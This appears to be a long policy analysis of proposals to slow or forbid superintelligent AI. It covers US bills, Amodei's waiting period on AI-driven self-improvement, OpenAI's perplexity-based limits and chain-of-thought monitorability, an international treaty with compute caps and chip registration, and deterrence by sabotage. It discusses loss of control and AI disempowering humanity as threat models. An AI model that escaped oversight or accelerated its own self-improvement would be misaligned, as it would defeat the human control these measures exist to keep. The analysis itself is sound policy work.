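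The moratorium would end only if Congress passed laws under which the government approves AI products before release, workers share in the gains, and new data centres don't raise electricity bills or harm the climate. The laws would also have to give communities a veto over construction and require the data centres to create union jobs, and one of them would have to explicitly end the moratorium. The pause would continue for as long as Congress failed to agree, so deadlock would favour its supporters rather than, as usual, its opponents. But most of the conditions are unrelated to whether anyone can control advanced AI, so the moratorium could end with alignment unsolved, or continue over a dispute about electricity prices.

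The bill also bans exports of computing hardware for AI to any country without comparable laws, which makes it harder for AI companies to move abroad. Since hardly any country has such laws, American chip makers would lose most of their foreign market for AI chips, as well as sales for new construction at home. This gives another rich industry a reason to fight the bill.

### Prohibiting superintelligence outright

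The bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September defines superintelligence more narrowly than their summary from earlier that month. The summary covered systems that match human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the bill covers systems that exceed human abilities "across most domains" or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Casar said the bill also targets recursive self-improvement.

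Sanders and Casar's bill to ban artificial superintelligence would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and have any superintelligence destroyed. Advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who evade the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

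Neither this bill nor the data-centre bill has become law. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which improves the odds of a hearing. But Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence", and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

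### Amodei's five principles

The outline that Amodei published on 30 November is less drastic than either bill, although its last two parts would restrict development itself. He wants Congress to pass a law with these elements:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a model's dangers before releasing it, and InfoCom reports that the duty would also cover training and internal use.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would run mandatory tests, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.
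3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with nearly the same access as employees would judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and whether it follows them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the abilities of future ones. In the wording that Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* gives, a qualified agency could extend the wait considerably.
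5. **Pacing.** In WPXI's account, the government could stop a company from training or deploying a model above a set level of capability if the company's safeguards had not improved to match.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. A company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

The first three elements would mostly produce information, and their value depends on what happens when that information is bad. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, supports them but doubts they have "teeth". A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. He says Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate one as its real policy. Evaluators inside a company would make it harder to reveal so little, but he thinks that, to protect trade secrets, companies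 have not given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implies.

### How the waiting period would work

Curbing the use of AI to design better AI is the biggest question in the pacing debate, according to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*. Amodei's answer is to wait before using a new model to help build the next, so that people can study it first. He compares this to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away.

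An example with invented numbers shows what the rule would do. Suppose the next model needs 180 days of research with the present model's help. A newly trained model could do the same research faster, but until the wait ends the researchers have to continue with the old one. The table gives the total number of days that the research takes:

| Speed of the new model compared with the old | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
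|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 90 | 97 | 120 | 135 |
| Ten times as fast | 18 | 31 | 72 | 99 |

In the first row with a 90-day wait, the old model does half the work in 90 days and the new one does the rest in 45, so the wait makes the research take one and a half times as long. When the new model is ten times as fast, the same wait makes the research take five and a half times as long. Like a control rod, the rule therefore slows development only slightly while AI contributes modestly, and slows it most when self-improvement is about to run away.

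But the last figure still allows more than three new generations a year, each perhaps far stronger than the one before, which would give people about three months to understand each one. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI called the proposed waits "too fast" and said the plan would let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement. If he is right about the danger, the agency's power to extend the wait matters more than the initial number of days.

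Companies could also improve their models in steps too small to trigger the waiting period. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed the waiting period. Safety research is harder to handle. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version of the rule that exempts safety work, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which research counts as safety. The distinction between safety and capability research is often unclear, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

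### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei wants to slow down because he thinks safety research is falling behind at what he calls the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". METR, an outside non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found some support for this. It examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. It attributed much of the gain to help from AI.

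Amodei opposes stopping altogether because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits in medicine and science are large, and that companies can build AI safely. He adds that carefully built systems are likely to be among the best defences against carelessly built ones. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely.

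The benefits of AI alone can't settle whether to pause. Suppose a year's delay in medical progress caused ten million deaths. With about eight billion people alive, a year's pause would still prevent more deaths in expectation than it caused if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than one-eighth of a percentage point. Anyone who takes that chance seriously has to ask whether a pause would lower it, and the answer depends on Amodei's other reasons.

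The argument about authoritarian states applies to a country that pauses alone. It has little bearing on a pause that China joins, and the findings in the data-centre bill quote Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. Mowshowitz asks him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone, and presumes he would not. If so, Amodei's objection to a joint pause rests on AI's benefits and on the belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz can't find a reason in the essay for holding that belief, or for expecting Anthropic to notice in time if it were wrong.

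The fifth principle also brings Amodei's position closer to that of his critics, because it amounts to a conditional pause. If a model reached a threshold and nobody could improve the safeguards, its developer would have to stop there, perhaps for years. How often this happened would depend on where the government set the thresholds and what it accepted as an improvement.

### OpenAI's limits and the trouble with perplexity

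OpenAI's proposal of the same day calls for proof of safeguards at each step and for limits on superintelligence. The limits are needed because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The proposal is for standards that all developers share, but it does not cover how a government would enforce them, and a private agreement to observe them might well violate antitrust law.

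The first test would be monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Developers now rely heavily on reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggests that developers might have to invent a successor to this method before they could pass the first limit.

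He wants to set the limits partly by perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the actual next token in text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. On OpenAI's main test, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the model's typical probability for the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the logarithm is between 0.68 and 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 50%.

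Perplexity has real advantages as a trigger. Developers can follow it while a model trains, so they could stop a run before it crossed a limit. It also takes account of better pretraining methods, which a compute cap ignores. But as a yardstick for law it has at least five weaknesses, the first four of which Pachocki acknowledges:

- **Companies can't easily compare scores.** They use different test texts and training data. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, which outsiders don't have.
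- **The score doesn't measure any particular task.** A limit at 0.70 would not say whether a model could design a virus.
- **It ignores what happens after pretraining.** Teaching a model to reason at length greatly increases its abilities and leaves its perplexity unchanged.
- **Nobody knows the lowest possible score.** Some of any text is unpredictable, and as models approach that floor, ever smaller improvements in the score will go with ever larger gains in ability.
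- **Nobody knows where the dangers lie on the scale.** Researchers learned which abilities went with which score only after they had built the models.

The third and perhaps worst weakness is that a much newer model can have nearly the same perplexity as an older one. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz gives the example of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed the progress between them, including the first models trained to reason. Perplexity could therefore supplement tests of what finished models can do, and Pachocki himself proposes using it with other measurements.

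Other developers have not readily accepted the idea. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score doesn't prove accuracy, and that Microsoft's head of AI says companies' scores are not directly comparable. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date for one.

### What existing law can stop

The strongest legal power of this kind now in force is in Europe. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It can also require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers could keep a dangerous model off the European market, but they could hardly stop an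 American company from training the model in Texas and using it there for research.

American states have focused on disclosure. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't give officials the power to veto a model. New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have forbidden the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated a final version much closer to California's. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

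States can forbid particular uses of AI. Illinois, for example, has prohibited AI from providing therapy since 2025. The ban restricts what a company may sell to people in the state, but not how powerful a model it may train.

In June, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary process for sharing models with the federal government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The White House accord of September is also voluntary. So no American law clearly lets an official halt a training run because the resulting model might be too capable.

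### Regulating a harm that nobody has seen

Many legislators will hesitate to restrict a profitable industry on the basis of a forecast, and some experts tell them it is wrong. In Scientific American, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, accuses the big companies of jumping on a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. Giansiracusa, also quoted there, expects progress to continue and sees no great cause for concern. Others suspect the warnings are a business strategy.

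METR is independent of Anthropic, so its estimate makes the acceleration harder to dismiss as publicity, but faster progress on well-defined tasks is still far from loss of control. A better reply is that a law can make its restrictions depend on evidence. Amodei's waiting period has little effect if AI contributes little to research, and a threshold well above current models restricts no one if no model ever reaches it. This reply doesn't defend the data-centre bill, which would impose its burdens immediately whether or not the danger is real.

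Defining which AI to ban may be harder than persuading people to ban it. The British cloning law described a single physical act, but whether an AI exceeds people "across most domains" depends on which domains one lists and which people one compares it with. The alternative test, whether an AI could disempower humanity, is closer to what people fear, but nobody can safely test for that. Vagueness matters in a law that can carry a 20-year prison sentence, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if it is unclear what it forbids.

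Lawmakers could ban something measurable that comes well before superintelligence. For example, a law might require permission for any training run above a compute limit, and let an agency lower the limit as methods improve. Such a law would also forbid some harmless models, and the wider the safety margin, the more useful technology people would have to give up.

### Lobbying, federal override and capture

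AI companies can also try to get a weak federal law that cancels stronger state ones. In 2025, Republicans tried to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's tax bill. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei opposed it. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. According to Bullock, the only federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws. The draft would also have prevented the government from blocking dangerous models unless catastrophic harm was imminent.

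That is very different from the law Amodei describes in his essay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he says a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". To find out which position is real, Bullock suggests that somebody write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill. Until then, lawmakers have good reason to give more weight to the company's lobbying than to the essay.

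Even a strong law might serve the companies it regulates. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that firms with large legal teams would write the rules for frontier laboratories and then shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei says much about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who could switch it off.

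Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear a different kind of capture, in which examiners who review models one at a time end up officially approving dangerous work. They think this will happen because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be. Their worry applies to licences and to Amodei's second and fifth principles, but much less to a fixed ban or compute cap, which leaves officials little to bargain over.

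A law that applies only above a high threshold would spare small companies, which answers part of Le Pogam's complaint. But a newcomer that reached the frontier would face the full burden just as it began to threaten the incumbents. Governments can reduce the risk by choosing evaluators whom the companies don't pay and by publishing the reasons for each approval. Lawmakers still have to choose between fixed rules, which go out of date, and regulators' discretion, which companies can influence.

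### Development abroad and the cost of pausing alone

Researchers who leave a country that bans their work can't take its data centres with them. The United States also has some control over where chips go. Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and to cut off Chinese access to foreign data centres, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Such controls would do less to stop Chinese companies from continuing AI development with the chips they already have.

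Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese companies kept their present speed while American ones stood still, each month of pause would use up a month of lead. If they slowed to half speed, it would use up half a month. The table shows how much of the lead would be gone:

| Length of American pause | 6-month lead, China at full speed | 12-month lead, China at full speed | 6-month lead, China at half speed | 12-month lead, China at half speed |
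|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 23% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| 90 days | 50% | 25% | 25% | 12% |
| 6 months | 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | China 6 months ahead | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Half speed is only an illustration, but there are reasons to expect some slowing. Chinese companies learn from American models by training on their outputs, copying proven methods, and sometimes stealing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't do this. During an American pause, they would gradually run out of new things to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it limited compute or automated research. Only delaying releases might not shrink the lead at all, because Chinese companies would have to wait for the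 models too.

Amodei's waiting period would cause a smaller delay, but the delay would recur with every generation of models. In the earlier example with a model twice as fast, a 90-day wait added 45 days, so four generations would use up a six-month lead if Chinese companies didn't slow down. With a model ten times as fast, the wait added 81 days, and the lead would be gone before the end of the third generation. The wait would therefore cause the longest delay when self-improvement was most dangerous, and an agency thinking of extending it would have to consider how close China was. A country acting alone could probably pause for a few months without losing its lead, but a permanent ban on superintelligence would eventually use up any lead unless other countries adopted one too.

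## A treaty that forbids superintelligence, and the countries that stay out

A treaty would spare a country most of the disadvantage of pausing alone, because its rivals would have to stop too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft with fifteen articles in November 2025. MIRI is a non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. They admit that neither government is worried enough to sign. They accept that the plan would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead, but they think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it.

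### Two governments in charge

Under Article I, each member promises not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone on its territory from building it. Members must also help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop non-members. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would be hard to prove that a system meets this definition, which is also a problem for the American bills. Article II therefore requires no test, and counts any unauthorised development beyond the agreement's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

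Article III gives control to an Executive Council. The council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and would act only when both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency the body's head could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

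This arrangement lets the two most important countries, the United States and China, decide quickly, but it gives each a veto over inspections of itself. Under Article X, foreign inspectors making a challenge inspection must get into a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the council agrees to the visit. Under Article XI, the council also needs both countries' votes to find that a member has broken the rules. A country that blocked an inspection would look guilty, and under Article X both governments also check on each other with their own intelligence services. But if either became convinced that the other was cheating, the accused country could block the council from acting.

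*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has many of the same rules but a different council. Its council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries, and a majority could order an inspection. Neither superpower could veto an inspection, but each might refuse to join a body that could outvote it on a matter of national survival. The two-member council is probably easier for the United States and China to accept, but harder for other countries.

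### What happens to a training run

Article IV sorts training runs by the amount of compute they use. The limits are lower for further training of a model that already existed when the agreement began:

| Training compute | New model | Further training of an older model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval | Forbidden |
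| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | Forbidden |

To get approval, a developer must report the run in advance and let the technical body see the code and data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must then agree in writing. The developer may use only training methods on an approved list, and the technical body can halt the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is three times the agreement's limit, so nobody could train a new model with that much compute. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, the top AI chip of 2023, could complete such a run in about three and a half days. A run one-tenth as large, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would be legal if both inspectors approved. But a company that spent the same amount of compute on improving DeepSeek-V3 would break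 the stricter limit for older models. The agreement sets this stricter limit because anyone can download the weights of many powerful models and no government can recall them. It leaves people free to use these models but tries to stop anyone from making them much stronger.

These limits are far below what leading companies use. According to MIRI's *Summary*, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. The agreement would therefore go further than a pause and forbid many new models weaker than existing ones. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and that developers will get more out of the same compute as methods improve.

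### Registering chips and restricting research

Enforcing these limits would require knowing where the chips are. Article V covers every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Members would have 120 days to find all such clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. They would then update the register every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Under Article VI, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a registered site, and the council could cap yearly production. Article VII would let inspectors check what the chips are doing.

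Training methods have recently become about three times as efficient each year. If that continued, small clusters that seem safe to ignore now would soon need inspection. A cluster of 16 H100s would currently take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. After two years of efficiency gains, the same cluster could match today's 10^24 FLOP model in about 81 days. After four years it would need only nine days, and eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers as well.

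Article VIII would therefore restrict research on methods that make general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to spread training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish research that the technical body prohibits. Article IX would require each country to punish violations, and would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers and place auditors in the riskiest organisations.

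Scher and colleagues don't like the research ban, but they think a cap on compute would fail without it. They estimate that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, so governments could keep track of many of the key people. But the ban might still miss some research. By their own figures, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could work on a completely different approach to AI without anyone noticing. The ban would also face a legal challenge in the United States. Since 1946, American law has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech.

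A government could abuse the power to monitor researchers and data centres. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave it in the hands of ten people or fewer. That comparison helps their case only with people who expect superintelligence soon, since anyone else will see new government powers that prevent no danger.

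The remaining articles cover how the treaty can change and how members can leave. Under Article XIII, the technical body would test new models to see whether the limits need to change. Under Article XIV, members would review the agreement every three years, but only the council could amend it, so a member outside the council would have to accept new rules without a vote. Article XV would let a member leave after twelve months' notice, provided it first gives up or disables its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment.

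### What stays legal, and how governments might get there

Under the agreement, the public would give up future improvements to AI products but could keep using existing ones, including chatbots, which companies could still run on monitored chips. Researchers could still build narrow systems for medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate models, and the technical body could grant exceptions to the compute limits for safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars.

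The plan lets people keep running existing models, which is a weak point. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running those models couldn't bring superintelligence much closer. Newer models may well do more, since METR attributes much of Anthropic's recent speed-up to help from AI. If models can now speed up AI research, inspectors have to check what people use them for as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues expected checks on use to be more invasive and possibly unworkable.

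They suggest that governments approach the agreement in six stages:

1. The United States and China declare that neither will be the first to use AI to attack the other's power grids, hospitals or financial systems, and each begins to track its chips.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, report on their most powerful systems once a year and warn each other of large training runs.
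3. They negotiate limits and try out methods of inspection together.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on alignment, and governments on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI, so they have hardly begun the first stage. Companies would continue to train stronger models until the fourth stage, and each year of delay would leave more chips to find and more capable models in circulation. The draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies advises against small first steps, on the grounds that the situation is already out of control and may not become much clearer before it is too late. But treaties on nuclear weapons grew out of years of talks and partial measures, and two governments that distrust each other seem unlikely to accept inspectors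 in their data centres before they have tried something easier.

### A treaty with a compute cap and a conditional treaty

Miotti (2023) drafted an earlier version of this idea, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, while at the AI company Conjecture. Governments would regulate systems trained with more than 10^21 FLOP and ban those above 10^24. The ban covers developing, possessing and using such systems, so it would now outlaw essentially every leading chatbot. It also forbids human-level AI, regardless of how much compute its developers used.

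Enforcement is the weakest part of Miotti's draft. Governments would declare their own stocks of chips and rehearse emergency plans for stopping a training run, but they would promise only to negotiate in good faith over an agency that could check their compliance. They would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a conditional treaty that would allow frontier training to continue under strict supervision. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit where two of them work, outlined the idea in *Time* in 2024. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in Britain and several other countries, would set a compute threshold. They would examine each model above the threshold during training, and accredited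 auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would not exempt an international laboratory.

| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a halt | More than 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of an older model | More than 10^24 FLOP, or human-level ability | A finding of unacceptable risk |
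| How long it lasts | No end date, though leaders could lift it once they thought superintelligence safe to build | Until an international agency has compelling evidence of safety | Until the institutes judge the risk acceptable |
| Who enforces it | The United States and China, if necessary by force | Each government at home, and an agency still to be negotiated | Each government at home, perhaps with international inspectors |
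| A new run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | Forbidden | Legal unless the institutes object |

The conditional treaty would require governments to give up much less, so they might sign it sooner. But it relies heavily on tests, and Britain's institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also leave it unclear what happens when the institutes can't tell whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. They first write that the institutes should be convinced that it doesn't, and then that development should pause if the institutes determine that it does. Because the tests are so unreliable, the first standard could stop most frontier training, while the second might stop hardly any.

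Trust between countries is also a problem. An institute may get full access only to models built in its own country, so China would have to accept American judgements of American models, and vice versa. A compute limit is a cruder measure of danger, but a foreign government can more easily check whether a developer has complied.

### Whether a coalition can manage without everyone

Holdouts, the countries that refuse to join or later leave, could undo any of these treaties. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They argue that a coalition led by these two could prevent this without persuading everyone to join, because it could deny holdouts the means to build superintelligence.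 The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can train a frontier model without thousands of specialised chips.
2. The coalition controls the supply of those chips. NVIDIA designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced factories use. Two or three companies dominate the necessary memory.
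3. Few chips reach holdouts through smuggling.
4. A holdout can't get around the embargo by renting chips over the internet.

Training now requires thousands of chips, but the coalition can't guarantee that it always will. Its research ban would not apply to scientists in a country that stayed out. They could keep looking for training methods that need fewer chips, starting from powerful models that anyone can download, though having few chips for experiments would slow them down.

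The coalition's control over the supply of chips depends on whether China joins. If it does, its chip industry comes under the same inspections as everyone else's, and hardly any other country could quickly replace TSMC and ASML. If China stays out, the coalition can't cut it off from chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's own emerging supply chain makes "some notable AI chips". Existing American export controls give some idea of what an embargo on China would achieve. Chinese companies are only months behind American ones despite these controls, although that is partly because they learn from American models.

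If China joined and later left, it would be almost as hard to deal with as if it had never joined. To guard against this, the agreement requires both council members to consent to any sale of chipmaking machines, even between member countries. It also requires a departing country to give up its chips, but China could refuse, and the United States would then have to decide whether to use force.

The coalition would also need to include the countries where the key companies are based. Taiwan is an awkward case because China doesn't recognise it as a state, but a place can follow a treaty's rules without being a party, at least if a powerful ally wants it to. Taiwan already does this with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. It considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United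 States.

Smuggling is harder to dismiss. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even a small part of that would matter to a holdout, as the time it would need for a run of 10^26 FLOP shows. That is a hundred times the agreement's limit, and the size at which California's AI law begins to apply:

| Smuggled H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
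|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

An embargo that let through a thousand chips might be good enough, because a large training run on them would take years, but ten thousand would be too many. Ten thousand is only a tenth of the lower estimate for China, so enforcement would have to be much better than it has been so far.

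There are reasons to think a chip embargo could be effective. Smugglers have been supplying a huge market whose government wanted the chips, but under the agreement that government would help find smuggled chips. Spy agencies can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, and chips become obsolete or fail within several years. But a country that had legally bought many chips before the agreement could train models during those years, so the embargo would do little to stop it at first.

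The premise about renting is the strongest, because the rented chips would be in members' data centres, where inspectors could see forbidden training. If inspections weren't enough, members could stop renting chips to holdouts, or even block their access to AI models. The argument is convincing for small countries with few chips, less so for those that have already stockpiled them, and it fails if the holdout is China.

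### What might persuade a country to join

Scher and colleagues would make membership a condition of access to AI hardware. Members could own large chip clusters, buy new chips and run approved systems under supervision, and the coalition would try to deny all of this to everyone else. This is a good deal for a country with no prospect of leading in AI, which would give up a race it would not have won and could buy the chips it needs to run today's models. Access to the models themselves is a weaker incentive, because some good ones are already free to download.

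Scholefield and colleagues review proposals that add other rewards. Members could pool researchers and money in a joint laboratory, or share the benefits of AI with countries that have no AI of their own. Robert Trager and others suggest that an international body certify countries that follow common safety standards, and that certified countries restrict trade in AI products with the rest. If the United States and China both restricted trade this way, most other countries would have a strong commercial reason to comply. Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include means of enforcement.

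The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, worked in much this way. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, so staying out meant losing customers and suppliers. Developing countries got extra time to comply, and a fund set up in 1990 helped them pay for the change. China and India joined soon afterwards, and eventually every member of the United Nations did.

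Trade and money could probably bring in most countries that want AI for ordinary purposes. They are less likely to persuade a government that wants superintelligence in order to dominate its rivals or avoid being dominated. Countries that gave up the old coolants could still have refrigerators because manufacturers had developed substitutes, but an older chatbot can't give such a government the power it wants. A trade deal is worth less to that government the more it believes superintelligence would give it a decisive advantage.

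The leading countries would be the hardest to persuade to join. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's account of the conditional treaty compares them to large polluters, which have resisted climate measures that cost them more than others. The United States would have to give up its lead in AI and much of the value that investors expect from it. Sharing the benefits of AI would not compensate the country, because it already has the benefits that would be shared.

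### Sanctions and the use of force

For holdouts that can't be persuaded, Scher and colleagues would begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Such pressure has had limited success in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and has probably kept the number of nuclear-armed states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. North Korea withdrew from the treaty, tested its first bomb in 2006 and kept its programme despite Security Council sanctions.

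The world has lived with those exceptions, because a country with a few bombs can still be deterred. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built by a holdout would be as dangerous as a full nuclear war. If they are right, a treaty as successful as the nuclear one would still fail. Sanctions would also have to work before the holdout built a superintelligence, and those on North Korea have not worked in twenty years.

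Article XII therefore allows "Protective Actions". If a member has credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence, it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or bomb the data centre. It should normally try other measures first. It must limit harm to civilians and explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government. Other members agree not to retaliate.

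Scher and colleagues point to precedents such as Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to strike back with. Treaty members promise not to retaliate, but a holdout has made no such promise. The legal basis for such attacks is also disputed. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to an armed attack that has occurred, and many lawyers would not count a training run as one.

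The council is supposed to review each attack afterwards, but it could not condemn an American or Chinese attack unless the attacker voted for the condemnation. This gives smaller countries reason both to join the coalition and to fear it.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that even without a treaty, states would use force against a bid for superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

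Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect rivals to attack a state's superintelligence project, because a superintelligence would threaten them whether or not the state could control it. Attacking the project would be quite easy. Spies could corrupt the training data or the model's weights, hackers could attack the cooling or the power supply, and as a last resort a missile could destroy the data centre. Protecting the project would be much harder. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Any state that sought dominance through AI would therefore expect its project to fail, and would have good reason not to start.

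Hendrycks and colleagues prefer deterrence to a voluntary moratorium, which they consider toothless. They argue that armed forces want some of the abilities a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, and that without inspections each side would assume the other was cheating. The MIRI agreement meets much of this criticism because it has inspections and permits force. Hendrycks and colleagues still see an advantage in deterrence because states only have to understand their position, not negotiate an agreement, but a president who calls the danger a hoax lacks the understanding that deterrence requires.

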